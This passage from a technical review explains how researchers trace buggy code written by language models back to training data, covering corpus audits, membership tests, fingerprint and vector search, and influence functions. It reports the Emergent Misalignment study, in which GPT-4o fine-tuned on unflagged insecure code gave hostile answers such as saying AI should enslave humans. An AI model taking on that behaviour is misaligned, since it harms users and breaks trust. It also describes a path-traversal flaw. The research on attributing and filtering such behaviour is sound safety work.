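In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) measured how much of the corpus is out of date in this sense. They used World of Code, an archive of the version histories of nearly all public projects, to check whether any project had later changed a file that appears in The Stack v2. About 17.3% of the file versions had a newer version, and 17.3% of those had been changed in a commit whose message contained a word such as "fix" or "bug". About 3% of the corpus, or some 17 million file versions, therefore had a likely fix available.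 Half of the updates dated from June 2020 or earlier, years before the corpus was built.

Removing duplicates helped only partly. In the smaller, deduplicated version of the dataset used for most of the StarCoder2 family, 10.2% of the files had newer versions, and 14.4% of those had a likely fix. Nearly 20,000 files had a later version whose commit message mentioned a publicly catalogued vulnerability, and these messages covered 6,947 different vulnerabilities.

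These counts are approximate. When Jahanshahi and Mockus checked 20 of the supposed fixes by hand, three were not clearly fixes. A commit that mentions a vulnerability may also change files that were not vulnerable. The audit shows that models trained on The Stack v2 had access to many outdated files, but Jahanshahi and Mockus did not test whether those files affected the models' output.

*Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues, 2025) traces one flawed piece of code from its early copies to the output of chatbots. The code is a small web server for the JavaScript platform Node.js that sends visitors files from a public folder. It appends the requested path to the folder's path and opens the result. In a file path, `..` means the folder above, so a request for `../../etc/passwd` can reach a system file outside the public folder, a flaw known as path traversal.

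The pattern dates from around 2010 and spread through a code-sharing page, a community document at Mozilla, Stack Overflow and programming courses. Some readers suspected a problem, but others insisted that the code was safe. Akhoundali and colleagues think ordinary testing misled them, because web browsers and the download tool `curl` normally remove the `..` before sending a request. An attacker can use a program that leaves it in. The researchers searched GitHub, attacked isolated copies of the projects they found, and confirmed that 1,756 were exploitable.

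They then asked eight chatbots, ten times each, for a file server that used no third-party libraries. Of the 80 programs, 76 were vulnerable. When the researchers asked the chatbots to secure what they had written, 42 of the 80 were still vulnerable. When they asked for a secure server from the start, 56 were vulnerable. GPT-3.5 never produced a safe version. That model is several generations old, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

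Akhoundali and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had learned the vulnerable pattern. This is likely, given how widespread the pattern was, but they did not check any training corpus and could not tell whether the GitHub projects or the teaching material had mattered more. Joining the two paths is also the obvious way to write such a server, so a model that had never seen this code might well do the same, as might a programmer.

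### Membership tests for closed corpora

Outsiders who can't search the training corpus have to rely on a membership test, which scores a snippet and classifies it as training data if the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest score is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the snippet's tokens, which is assumed to be higher for code in the training data. *Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming Education* (2026) proposes using such tests to check whether a model has already seen a programming assignment. These tests require token probabilities, which a closed model's developer may not provide.

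It is hard to tell whether a model saw a piece of code in training, because much code is predictable. In a Python loop, a model can predict the `in` that follows `for` whether or not it has seen that loop. *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared nine tests for this on eight code models, using 9,600 functions in Python, Java and C++. Several of the tests try to correct for predictability. One uses only the least probable tokens. Another subtracts a smaller model's score, assuming that both models predict ordinary code well but the larger one has memorized more of its training data. A third compares the snippet with slightly altered versions.

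In these tests, code usually counts as part of the training data only if it appears there exactly. Li, Wei and colleagues consider this too narrow, because renaming variables or changing the layout doesn't change what a program does. When they altered the functions in these ways, the tests became less reliable.

*Trained Without My Consent* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) presents an earlier method, which tests a model on the parts of a program that are hardest to guess. It hides names, comments and text strings in a file and asks the model to fill them in. If the model recovers enough of them, a classifier judges that the file was in its training data. The tool, TraWiC, scored 83.87%, against 47.64% for NiCad, which searches for copied code. The paper confusingly describes the 83.87% both as the share of training files detected and as overall accuracy. Only overall accuracy would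 account for files wrongly flagged as training data.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs*, did the opposite, removing the most predictable parts of the code. Their method, SynPrune, uses 47 Python syntax rules to discard tokens such as closing brackets, then averages how unlikely the model rates the remaining tokens. They tested it on 1,000 functions from the Pile, an open corpus used to train all four of their models, and 1,000 functions from projects created after the models' release.

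SynPrune's AUROC averaged around 60% to 62% for each model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen training function scores higher than a randomly chosen new one, so guessing would give 50%. At the chosen thresholds, SynPrune missed 66% to 87% of the longer training functions, depending on the model.

Even this modest result may not reflect memory. The training functions averaged 14 lines and the new ones 25, so a test could tell them apart partly by length. The published rule also classifies functions with high surprise as training data, which is backwards if models find familiar code less surprising. Short functions may be more surprising simply because they give a model little context. This would explain why SynPrune identified nearly all the short training functions on three of the four models but missed most of the long ones. Most of the competing methods scored well below 50%,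 which suggests that they were also responding to a difference between the two sets, but classifying in the wrong direction. One scored 32% on a model where SynPrune scored 61.3%, but would have scored 68% if its answers had been reversed.

*Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* (2025) notes that larger models can complete a seen snippet correctly in different words, so a test that expects the original completion fails to detect that the model saw the snippet. Al-Kaswan and colleagues considered tests based on the model alone too unreliable for their study. A developer could offer outsiders a more reliable test without releasing the corpus by providing a Bloom filter, which Marone and Van Durme point out holds only hashes of short pieces of the data.

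### From exposure to cause

Finding a bug in the training corpus does not prove that it caused a model to write the same bug. The pairs studied by Al-Kaswan and colleagues give some support for a causal link. Models reproduced the bug most often when only the buggy member of the pair was in the corpus, and several of the scores moved in the same direction.

However, the groups differed in more than exposure. Bugs in the bug-only group had survived an average of 14,152 commits, about three times as many as bugs in the group where neither version was in the corpus. A bug that survives longer has more time to be copied and collected. It may also survive because it looks right to programmers, and a model would probably write such a line anyway. The groups also differed on the length baseline, as the fix was the longer version in 59% of the fix-only pairs but only 48% of the bug-only pairs.

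The models also tended to write the bug when they had seen only the fix, or neither version, and exposure to that exact bug can't explain this. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that a bug can be the more natural continuation because a programmer originally wrote it there. The collection also includes only bugs that got past whatever review and testing the project had, which leaves out many of the more obvious ones.

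A fairer comparison would match pairs by the bug's lifetime, type and length, then test them on a second model whose training data contained neither version. If the second model wrote the bugs that the first had seen only in their buggy version just as often, exposure would not explain the difference. Even this comparison would not measure the influence of any particular training file.

It is also unsafe to infer that the training data had no influence on a bug labeled "neither version seen". The label means only that the filter found no matching block of 50 characters. Changing a variable name can break the match, even though the model may have learned the same mistake from the renamed code. The unchecked `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` has only 21 characters without its spaces, so a lookup has to include the code around it. In a newly written C program, that surrounding code may well be unique,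 and the line would then be labeled unseen even if the corpus contained the same call thousands of times.

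## Searching for training code that resembles the faulty output

A resemblance search can find a file that contains the same mistake under different variable names, which an exact lookup would miss. Unlike a Bloom filter, it also returns the file itself for an investigator to read.

### Tools for open models

In 2023, StarCoder's developers included such a search in a demonstration for the VS Code editor. *StarCoder* explains that this search follows the membership check and uses a BM25 index. BM25 adds up a score for every word that the query shares with a file. Rare words count for more, and repeated uses of a word add progressively less. BM25 also lowers the scores of long files, because they contain more words to match. In the share-price program with the outdated import, `urllib2` would count heavily and `import` hardly at all. BM25 ignores word order, so `if (n < limit)` and `if (limit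 < n)` get the same score, although one of them may be a bug.

Among more recent models, Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), seems to offer tracing that covers code. In November 2025, Ai2 made the training data, code and parameters public (*Olmo 3*, announcement) and connected the models to OLMoTrace, a tool that searches the training data for passages identical to parts of an answer. The pre-training data include codebases, so the search should reach them, but Ai2's published examples of tracing deal with general knowledge, creative writing and arithmetic. In the technical report, *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) also class Marin, Apertus and K2-V2 as fully open. The core of OLMoTrace is open source, so anyone with enough disk space could build a similar index of those models' training data.

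*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the 4.6 trillion training tokens of an earlier model, OLMo 2, in about 4.5 seconds per answer. Its index lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there, so passages that begin the same way are next to each other. To find the longest match from a given starting point in the answer, the tool looks up where the text from that point would belong in the list. The passage with the longest identical beginning must be directly before or after that place, so one lookup is enough. The tool does this for every starting point, keeps the matches that are long or contain unusual words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each.

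OLMoTrace never extends a match past a full stop or a line break. This suits prose, but a function copied in full would appear as a series of one-line matches, possibly in different documents. The full stop in a call such as `cursor.execute(query)` could also split a match, and a renamed variable ends one.

Ai2's *Going beyond open data* describes using OLMoTrace to debug a 13-billion-parameter model that gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, although its pre-training data stopped in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the same phrase in the fine-tuning examples, and Ai2 removed such dates from the fine-tuning data of its 32-billion-parameter model. Ai2 does not report whether this stopped the larger model from giving a false cutoff.

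In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) had less success. He asked the model for his own biography and received false claims about where he had worked. The matching documents shared stock phrases with the answer, such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", but had nothing to do with him. The wrong details in the biography appeared in ordinary phrases, unlike the false date, which was part of a distinctive one. Faulty code is often similar to the biography because most of its lines are routine.

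### Comparing fingerprints

Renaming a variable breaks an exact match but leaves most of the surrounding code unchanged. Winnowing, the algorithm behind the plagiarism checker MOSS, takes advantage of this by comparing many short, overlapping pieces of code.

1. Remove comments, spaces and line breaks.
2. Run every sequence of k consecutive symbols through a hash function, which turns it into a number.
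3. Slide a window over the list of numbers, w at a time, and keep the smallest number in each window. The numbers kept are the file's fingerprints.
4. Compare two files by the fingerprints they have in common.

The symbols can be tokens or single characters. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) uses characters, with k = 5 and w = 4. For example, the ten characters `malloc(n*s` contain six five-character sequences: `mallo`, `alloc`, `lloc(`, `loc(n`, `oc(n*` and `c(n*s`. Suppose their hashes are 62, 17, 45, 88, 30 and 51.

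| Characters in the window | Hashes | Smallest |
|---|---|---|
| `malloc(n` | 62, 17, 45, 88 | 17 |
| `alloc(n*` | 17, 45, 88, 30 | 17 |
| `lloc(n*s` | 45, 88, 30, 51 | 30 |

The fingerprints are 17 and 30, so the algorithm stores two numbers instead of six. Each window covers eight characters. If another file also contains `malloc(n`, it has the same four hashes in a row, and the smallest of them is 17, so the two files are certain to share a fingerprint.

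The same argument holds for any shared run of eight symbols. Such a run contains 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 sequences of length five. Their hashes fill one window, so the smallest hash in that window is the same in both files. In general, Winnowing catches every shared run of at least w + k − 1 symbols. A shared run of seven gives only three common hashes. The fourth hash in a window may differ between the files and be the smallest in one of them, so a match isn't guaranteed. If the symbols are tokens, `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` has nine, so a run of eight is nearly the whole expression.

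A large search can still miss a match that the algorithm guarantees to find. To save time, Gurioli and colleagues ignore fingerprints that occur in more than 0.5% of files and check at most 64 hashes per query. They then rank the candidates by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of fingerprints two pieces of code share divided by the number of distinct fingerprints in the two combined. This measure puts long files at a disadvantage. Suppose a fragment has 20 fingerprints, all of which appear in its source file, which has 200. The source file scores 20/200, or 10%. An unrelated file with 30 fingerprints, 10 of them shared with the fragment, scores 10/40, or 25%, and ranks higher.

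A bigger problem for debugging is that faulty code and its corrected version have nearly the same fingerprints. Suppose a 300-character function contains `<` where it should have `<=`. The function has 296 sequences of five characters. Adding the missing character removes four of them and creates five new ones, so the two versions still share 292. A search for the faulty function could easily return a file with the correct version, so the investigator has to check the line containing the operator by eye.

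### SourceTracker

Checking fingerprints becomes slow in a large corpus. Gurioli and colleagues found that doubling the number of files slightly more than doubled the search time. They therefore combined Winnowing with SourceTracker, a model that turns a piece of code into a vector of 1,024 numbers, so that a fragment and the file it came from get similar vectors.

SourceTracker has 300 million parameters and consists of the first nine layers of an existing model for code search. Gurioli and colleagues trained it on a random sample of 10 million files from The Stack v2, with a tenth set aside for testing. They paired 60-token fragments with their complete files and processed 2,048 pairs at a time. For each fragment, training increased the similarity to its own file and reduced the similarity to the other 2,047 files. In half of the training, they replaced some of the words in the fragments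 with random strings so that the model would learn to cope with renaming.

The hybrid search first uses these vectors to find the 100 most similar files. A graph links each vector to close neighbours. The search starts among a few widely spaced vectors, moves repeatedly to a neighbour closer to the query, and continues in denser layers of the graph, so it compares the query with only a small part of the corpus. Winnowing then re-ranks the 100 candidates in about 0.3 milliseconds.

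To measure accuracy, Gurioli and colleagues searched for fragments in a collection of 100,000 files and renamed words in half of them. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank as a percentage. A search scores 100 if the correct file comes first, 50 if it comes second, 33 if it comes third, and so on.

| Fragment length in tokens | 7 | 15 | 30 | 60 | 120 | 480 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winnowing alone | 20.4 | 46.0 | 68.3 | 84.2 | 91.3 | 97.8 |
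| SourceTracker alone | 5.5 | 21.9 | 53.8 | 81.2 | 90.5 | 98.8 |
| Hybrid | 10.5 | 35.0 | 68.9 | 89.6 | 95.4 | 99.3 |

The hybrid works well on about six lines of code, the average length of a 60-token fragment. It does badly on one or two lines because the vector search often leaves the correct file out of the top 100, and Winnowing can't recover it. With seven tokens, the correct file came first in at most about a tenth of searches. Many bugs are that short. An investigator can improve the search by including the code around the bug, but the ranking then depends mostly on the surrounding code.

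Renaming reduced accuracy only a little. When Gurioli and colleagues raised the chance of replacing an eligible word from 10% to 60%, the hybrid's average score fell from 72.6 to 68.6. But a word was eligible only if it had more than three characters and appeared more than twice in the fragment. A seven-token fragment contains about two names on average, so the procedure would rarely have renamed anything in a fragment that short. Gurioli and colleagues did not test fragments with added, deleted or reordered statements.

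OLMoTrace, which uses exact matching, handled renaming much less well than the hybrid, scoring 44.3 on 60-token fragments compared with the hybrid's 89.6. These scores probably exaggerate the difference somewhat, because OLMoTrace's is for renamed code, while the hybrid's appears to come from the test in which half of the fragments kept their original names.

All these queries were pieces of files in the collection, so each had a known source. A model's output may have no single source, or may differ from its source in ways the test did not include. The collection was also tiny compared with a training corpus. Gurioli and colleagues estimate that the vector search would take only milliseconds with 100 billion files, but they did not measure accuracy at anything near that scale, and each additional file is another possible wrong answer.

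When the hybrid search missed the source, Gurioli and colleagues had a language model rate how strongly the query resembled the file returned instead. They consider these near misses useful, but even for the longest fragments, the average rating was 2.63 out of 5, compared with 4.91 for the true sources.

### What a match provides

If the search finds a file, the investigator can learn a good deal about it. Gurioli and colleagues point out that each file in The Stack v2 comes with its repository, commit dates, detected licences and permanent identifiers. The identifiers lead to the version history in the Software Heritage archive, which shows who made each commit. Software Heritage is also working on CodeCommons, which aims to link files to the discussions about them. Such a discussion might show that someone reported the bug years ago.

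The version history may also contain a later fix, as it probably does for the roughly 3% of The Stack v2 that Jahanshahi and Mockus identified. A fix for the Node.js file server that lets visitors read private files would show the investigator which check is missing. The investigator could then write a test for that check, turn the faulty pattern into a search rule, or use the corrected version as a fine-tuning example. The licence determines whether users may distribute code that the model has copied.

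A fix is just as useful if the model learned the mistake from somewhere other than the file. But a developer who wants to prevent the failure by changing the training data needs to know the cause, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading OLMoTrace's matches as causes.

### When resemblance misleads

A search for a common idiom, such as the unchecked `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, finds too many matches, and OLMoTrace would show ten of them at random. A fingerprint search might ignore the line if it occurs in more than one file in 200. The hybrid would favour files whose other code looks similar, but that similarity has little to do with how much each file contributed to the model's habit of omitting the check.

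A count would be more informative, and OLMoTrace's index can provide one quickly because identical strings are next to each other in its sorted list. But the string is the same whether or not the program has checked the size of n a few lines earlier. To compare safe and unsafe uses, the investigator would need a tool that analyses the code around each call.

A faulty program can also combine pieces of code that were harmless where the model learned them. Suppose one training file reads a visitor's name from a web form and prints a greeting. Another builds a database command by joining strings, but takes every string from a fixed list, so visitors cannot alter the command. If a model inserts the visitor's name into the joined command, it creates an SQL injection flaw that neither file contains. A search would return files like these, and deleting them would remove correct code from the corpus.

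OLMoTrace's display can hide the fact that a model has combined several sources. It merges overlapping matches, and Ai2 notes that a highlighted passage may not exist in full in any document. Gurioli and colleagues tested only exact and renamed copies, partly because of this problem. They write that when a model has changed code more heavily, it may have transformed one source or generalised from many, so a search has no unique correct answer to find. If all the retrieved files are sound, the model may have created the flaw by combining them, or the search may have missed a flawed source.

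Sometimes the training data that causes a failure looks nothing like the faulty output. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. The resulting model also gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

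A resemblance search starting from one of these answers would probably return science fiction and arguments from internet forums. GPT-4o may well have learned the ideas from such texts, but it was presumably trained on them before the fine-tuning, when it did not give these answers. The search would be unlikely to return a Python function with a security hole, because such code does not resemble the answers.

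Searching for the insecure code itself would also fail to explain why the models became hostile. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user had a legitimate reason to ask for it, such as a computer security class. Models trained on this version did not become hostile in the same way. A search that compares only code would not distinguish between the two sets of examples.

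## Estimating the effect of a single training example

Betley and colleagues connected the hostile answers to the insecure code by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original. The influence of a single training example, z, is defined by the same kind of comparison, between models trained with and without z. The difference in the attribution target f between these models is called the leave-one-out effect, and influence functions estimate it from the finished model.

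### From retraining to a formula

θ denotes the model's parameters, L(z, θ) the loss on example z, and R(θ) the average loss over all n training examples. The derivation starts from a model trained to the lowest possible R, at parameters θ̂. No small change to θ̂ lowers R, so the gradient ∇R(θ̂), which lists how fast R rises as each parameter increases, is zero. Zhu and Cangelosi then work out what happens if z counts for slightly more.

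1. Give z an extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ).
2. The minimum moves to θ̂ + Δ. The gradient has to be zero there too, so ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
3. For a small Δ, ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) is approximately HΔ. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply R curves in every direction. The change in ∇L is negligible because ε multiplies it. This leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0.
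4. Solving for Δ gives the change in the parameters, Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
5. The target changes by about ∇f(θ̂)ᵀΔ. Dividing by ε gives the change per unit of extra weight:

influence score of z = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) is the direction in which moving the parameters makes z less probable. The minus sign reverses it, because training on z makes z more probable. H⁻¹ then adjusts for curvature: z shifts the model very little in directions where R curves sharply, because even a small move there raises the average loss a lot, but can shift it a long way where R is nearly flat. ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ converts the shift into a change in the target. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n, which changes f by about −1/n times the score.

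If more weight on z makes a buggy line more likely, the score is positive when f is the line's log-probability and negative when f is its loss, which falls as probability rises. The sign also depends on the paper's convention. *Under the Influence* drops the minus sign because its score refers to removing z rather than giving it more weight. A developer who misreads the sign could delete examples that made the bug less likely. Checking the sign on an example whose effect is obvious helps prevent this mistake.

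### A corpus of ten cases

Suppose a toy model learns how common unsafe calls are from ten training cases, eight safe calls labelled 0 and two identical unsafe ones labelled 1. Its only parameter, θ, is also its output. The loss for a case with label y is the squared error (θ − y)², so the best fit is the average of the labels, 0.2. The target f is θ, so ∇f is 1.

For one of the unsafe copies, the gradient of the loss is 2 × (0.2 − 1) = −1.6. The second derivative of the squared error is 2 for every case, so H is 2. The score is therefore −1 × ½ × (−1.6) = 0.8, and removing the copy should change θ by about −1/10 × 0.8 = −0.08.

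Retraining on the other nine cases gives 1/9, or about 0.111, so the exact change is about −0.089. The estimate of −0.08 is slightly too small in magnitude because it uses the curvature of all ten cases, including the one-tenth contributed by the removed case. Dividing the estimate by 0.9 gives the exact change.

Removing both copies brings θ to 0, a change of −0.2. The two estimates for removing one copy at a time add up to only −0.16. The two exact effects add up to −0.178, which is also too small, because the remaining copy makes up for part of what the removed one contributed.

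The error is in the opposite direction if the corpus starts with only the eight safe calls. Adding either unsafe copy alone raises θ by 0.111, so the separate effects add up to 0.222, more than the 0.2 from adding both. The sum of near-duplicates' scores can therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether the copies are already in the corpus.

The shortfall grows as the mistake becomes more common. If 95 of 100 calls are unsafe, θ is 0.95, and the estimated effect of removing one unsafe call is −0.0005. The 95 estimates add up to −0.0475, but removing all 95 calls would change θ by −0.95, twenty times as much. A language model is far more complicated, so the exact ratio won't carry over. But if the vast majority of C code leaves `malloc` unchecked, as Blain and Noiseux believe, each such file would have a tiny score, and the sum of the scores could still miss most of the effect. An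 investigator would therefore have to test these files as a group.

A common mistake can also look like good data. Zhu and Cangelosi look for mislabelled data using self-influence, which is the effect of an example's weight on its own loss. A large value suggests that the rest of the data contradict the example. They found that 16 of the 20 highest-ranked images in a standard collection of handwritten digits were mislabelled or ambiguous. In the toy corpus of 100 calls, however, the size of the self-influence is 1.805 for each safe call and 0.005 for each unsafe one, so someone inspecting the highest-ranked examples would start with the correct code.

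The scores also can't be read as shares of responsibility, because they sum to zero. In the corpus of ten, each unsafe copy scores 0.8 and each safe call scores −0.2. The gradients of all the examples cancel at the minimum, so the scores there always sum to zero.

### Choosing the attribution target

The formula works for any target that changes smoothly with the parameters. A program's test result jumps between pass and fail, so investigators use the probability of the generated code as a stand-in. They have to choose how much of the code to include in that calculation.

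The log-probability of the whole output is the simplest choice, but often a poor one, because its gradient is a sum with one term per token. If a 200-token function has `<` where it needs `<=`, one term concerns the bug and the other 199 concern brackets, names and other ordinary code. The files with the highest scores may therefore just be good examples of that kind of function.

In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) added 97 harmful exchanges to 41,573 harmless chatbot conversations, along with 127 exchanges in which the assistant answered a harmful request safely. They then ranked the training examples by how closely each one's gradient matched that of a target. When the target was a long harmful response, the ranking often did a poor job of finding the harmful examples. The harmful tokens had strong gradients, but the ordinary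 tokens around them contributed more in total.

Pan and colleagues therefore changed the target for long responses. A safety classifier selected fewer than 200 suspicious training examples, people removed the false alarms, and the verified examples became the new target. The resulting ranking identified harmful examples more accurately than existing detection methods, and retraining on the filtered data made the models safer. In a separate test of gender bias, the answers were short enough to use as the target themselves.

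But with the new target, the method finds training data that act like known bad examples, so someone has to find a few bad examples first. A scanner could supply them for SQL injection, but CodeQL would not help with the overflows it missed in Blain and Noiseux's experiments.

Code has an advantage over chat because a bug fix shows exactly where the fault is. An investigator can take the log-probability of the faulty line alone, given the code before it. Most of that line may still be correct, as in `if (n < limit)`, where only the operator is wrong. Subtracting the log-probability of the fix helps to isolate the operator:

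f = log p(`if (n < limit)`) − log p(`if (n <= limit)`)

A file that only teaches the model to compare `n` with `limit` raises both terms by about the same amount, so most of its effect cancels, while a file that teaches the model to use `<` at that point still scores high.

*Under the Influence* compares the two kinds of target on sentences. For facts and two of the four grammatical patterns studied, the correct sentence alone gave much the same ranking as the contrast with an incorrect one. The contrast was essential for the other two patterns, including reflexives, where "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ by a single word. A wrong operator in otherwise ordinary code is a similar case.

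The contrast requires choosing a fix, and a bug may have several. Choosing a target is harder when the bug is an omission. The safe version of the unchecked allocation contains the same `malloc` line, so attributing that line would mostly show where the model learned to allocate memory. A better target would compare the probability of starting a size check at that point with the probability of going straight to the allocation.

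### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian H of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, which makes it too large to store, let alone invert. But the formula needs only the product of H⁻¹ and ∇f. As Zhu and Cangelosi explain, a program can compute this product once for each output under investigation, then multiply it by the gradient of each training example.

One algorithm, LiSSA, estimates the product H⁻¹∇f by repeated correction. In the toy corpus of ten, H is 2 and ∇f is 1, so the answer should be ½. With a step size of ¼, each round halves the previous result and adds 1. The results are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, approaching 2, and multiplying that limit by the step size gives ½. In a neural network, each round takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and an accurate result often takes thousands of rounds.

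EK-FAC avoids these rounds by simplifying the curvature. It treats each layer separately, ignoring interactions between layers, and replaces the layer's full curvature table with two smaller ones. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full table would have 10¹² entries, while the smaller ones have 10⁶ each. EK-FAC then adjusts the estimated curvature along the main directions. Fitting the approximation takes one or two passes over the training data.

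Real networks also need a substitute for H. Developers usually stop training before R reaches its minimum, at a point where R may curve downwards in some directions and the formula breaks down. Most methods therefore use a related matrix that never curves downwards, the Gauss–Newton Hessian, and add a small constant along its diagonal. *Under the Influence* warns that these changes move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect. According to Zhu and Cangelosi, the scores may still track the proximal Bregman response. This is roughly how much f would change if training resumed from the finished model with a new weight for z and a penalty for moving far from the model's current parameters and predictions. A developer who plans to correct an existing model may find this more useful than the leave-one-out effect.

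TracIn leaves out curvature altogether. A training step on z moves the parameters against z's gradient. If the output's gradient points in a similar direction, the same step makes the output more probable. TracIn adds up these effects over saved versions of the model, called checkpoints:

score = Σ ηₖ ∇L(output, θₖ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θₖ), summed over checkpoints k

Here ηₖ is the learning rate at checkpoint k, the size of the training steps. Both gradients are of a loss, so a positive score means z made the output more likely. Pan and colleagues used a variant that measures the angle between the gradients, ignoring their lengths, and compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers.

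Stopping training before the loss reaches its minimum also biases these scores, because they partly reflect what the model learned before fine-tuning. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by subtracting the score that the same example gets on the original model. It also averages scores from several stages of fine-tuning, since a single stage may fit the data too closely or too loosely. When used to trace false statements to training examples, the combined method had an average AUC of 91.64%, meaning that an example containing the false information ranked above one that didn't in about 92% of comparisons. For code, the correction could help separate a behavior that fine-tuning introduced from one the model already had.

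All these methods need a gradient for every training example. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) avoids most of this work by computing gradient similarities for only a sample of examples, then training a small encoder to turn text into vectors whose similarities give the same ranking. Scoring a new example then requires only its vector. With a target model of 4 billion parameters, this was 35 times as fast as LoGra, a method based on compressed gradients, and 18 times as fast when LoGra used a smaller stand-in for the target model.

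Kachler and colleagues also tested how well different methods could find 66 toxic examples in a pool of 10,000 conversations. The target model in this test had about a billion parameters. The accuracy measure, AUPRC, approaches 1 as the toxic examples move to the top of the ranking, and a random order would score about 0.007.

| Method | What it compares | AUPRC | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
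| BM25 | Words | 0.292 | Not given |
| Encoder before imitation training | Vectors | 0.544 | 126 |
| Influcoder | Vectors | 0.646 | 126, plus 247 for setup |
| GradSim | Gradients | 0.631 | 1,373 |
| LESS | Gradients of a small add-on to the model | 0.659 | 4,801 |
| DataInf | Gradients of such an add-on, corrected for curvature | 0.152 | 5,037 |

Influcoder came close to LESS's accuracy with a fraction of the compute. But the encoder had most of that accuracy before it was trained on influence, so ordinary similarity of meaning must explain much of the result. On the same hardware, GradSim would take about 2.6 years to score a corpus the size of DeepSeek-Coder's (603 million files), and Influcoder would take about three months, assuming the files are as long as these conversations.

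Influcoder's accuracy drops significantly on data unlike its training examples, so an encoder trained on chat would probably need retraining for code. It also approximates scores that omit the H⁻¹ term, so it reproduces any errors in those scores.

### What the top-ranked examples have in common

*Under the Influence* tests whether the highest-scoring examples are related to the behaviour being studied. The researchers chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without any sentences that had the property. The models were the size of GPT-2, and the largest corpus had 5.6 billion tokens. Removing the sentences usually removed the corresponding ability. Accuracy on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

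They then took the test sentences that only the full model got right, ranked the training sentences by influence using the contrast between correct and incorrect sentences, and counted how many of the top ten had the property. The best method reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but at most 51% for words that need a negation and for a pattern in questions, and 30% for reflexives. For facts, where a relevant sentence had to mention both entities, the figure was at most 35%.

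BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, which are easy to find by their wording. It matched the best influence method on the question pattern and did worse on everything else. K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, was the most consistent influence method, and GradSim was the weakest.

Some of the apparent misses may be real influences. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". When the researchers traced facts in a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the texts in K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two entities, such as Paris without France, while 19% mentioned both. A model trained on many mentions of "Paris" may well guess it more often. But 22% of the top-ranked texts were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.". The researchers attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gave very short texts too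 much weight. In a code corpus, the same choice might favour tiny files and stubs.

The researchers trained only one model per setting and ranked a sample of about 5 million sentences. Even so, the project used 1,730 GPU-hours, including failed runs. They checked whether the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but did not retrain the model without those sentences to measure their effect.

Gradient-based methods can also rate an example as relevant because of its format rather than its content. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) took questions from five benchmarks, including one on the behaviour of short Python programs, and presented each in seven answer formats, including true or false, multiple choice and JSON, a notation for structured data. They computed gradients for 64 examples of each of the 35 combinations and compared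 them on eight models. On a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, gradients from different benchmarks in the same format scored about 0.4, while those from the same benchmark in different kinds of format scored about 0.

The same preference affected which training data LESS selected. When the target was a multiple-choice benchmark, LESS chose examples with single-letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool. For a benchmark with short written answers, it chose examples with short answers at 1.9 times their share.

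The scores may still be correct, because training on single-letter answers does teach a model to answer in single letters, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that data in the right format often improve benchmark results. But their finding undermines the assumption that a high score means shared subject matter. They tested question-and-answer examples, using gradients without a curvature correction, so the figures may not apply to long programs or to EK-FAC. For a bug, subtracting the log-probability of the fixed code from that of the buggy code should reduce the effect of format, because the two versions are formatted almost identically. Kim and colleagues did not test this.

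Researchers also disagree about curvature. Kachler and colleagues cite Li et al. (2025), who found consistent performance problems with influence methods and partly blamed errors in estimating the inverse Hessian. Wu and colleagues leave out the Hessian, citing earlier evidence that it hardly affects the scores. But K-FAC, which corrects for curvature, beat GradSim, which does not, in *Under the Influence*. DataInf also corrects for curvature, yet it did far worse than GradSim in the toxicity test. Correcting for curvature seems to help when the estimate is good, but a poor estimate can give worse results than no correction.

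### Retraining to check the scores

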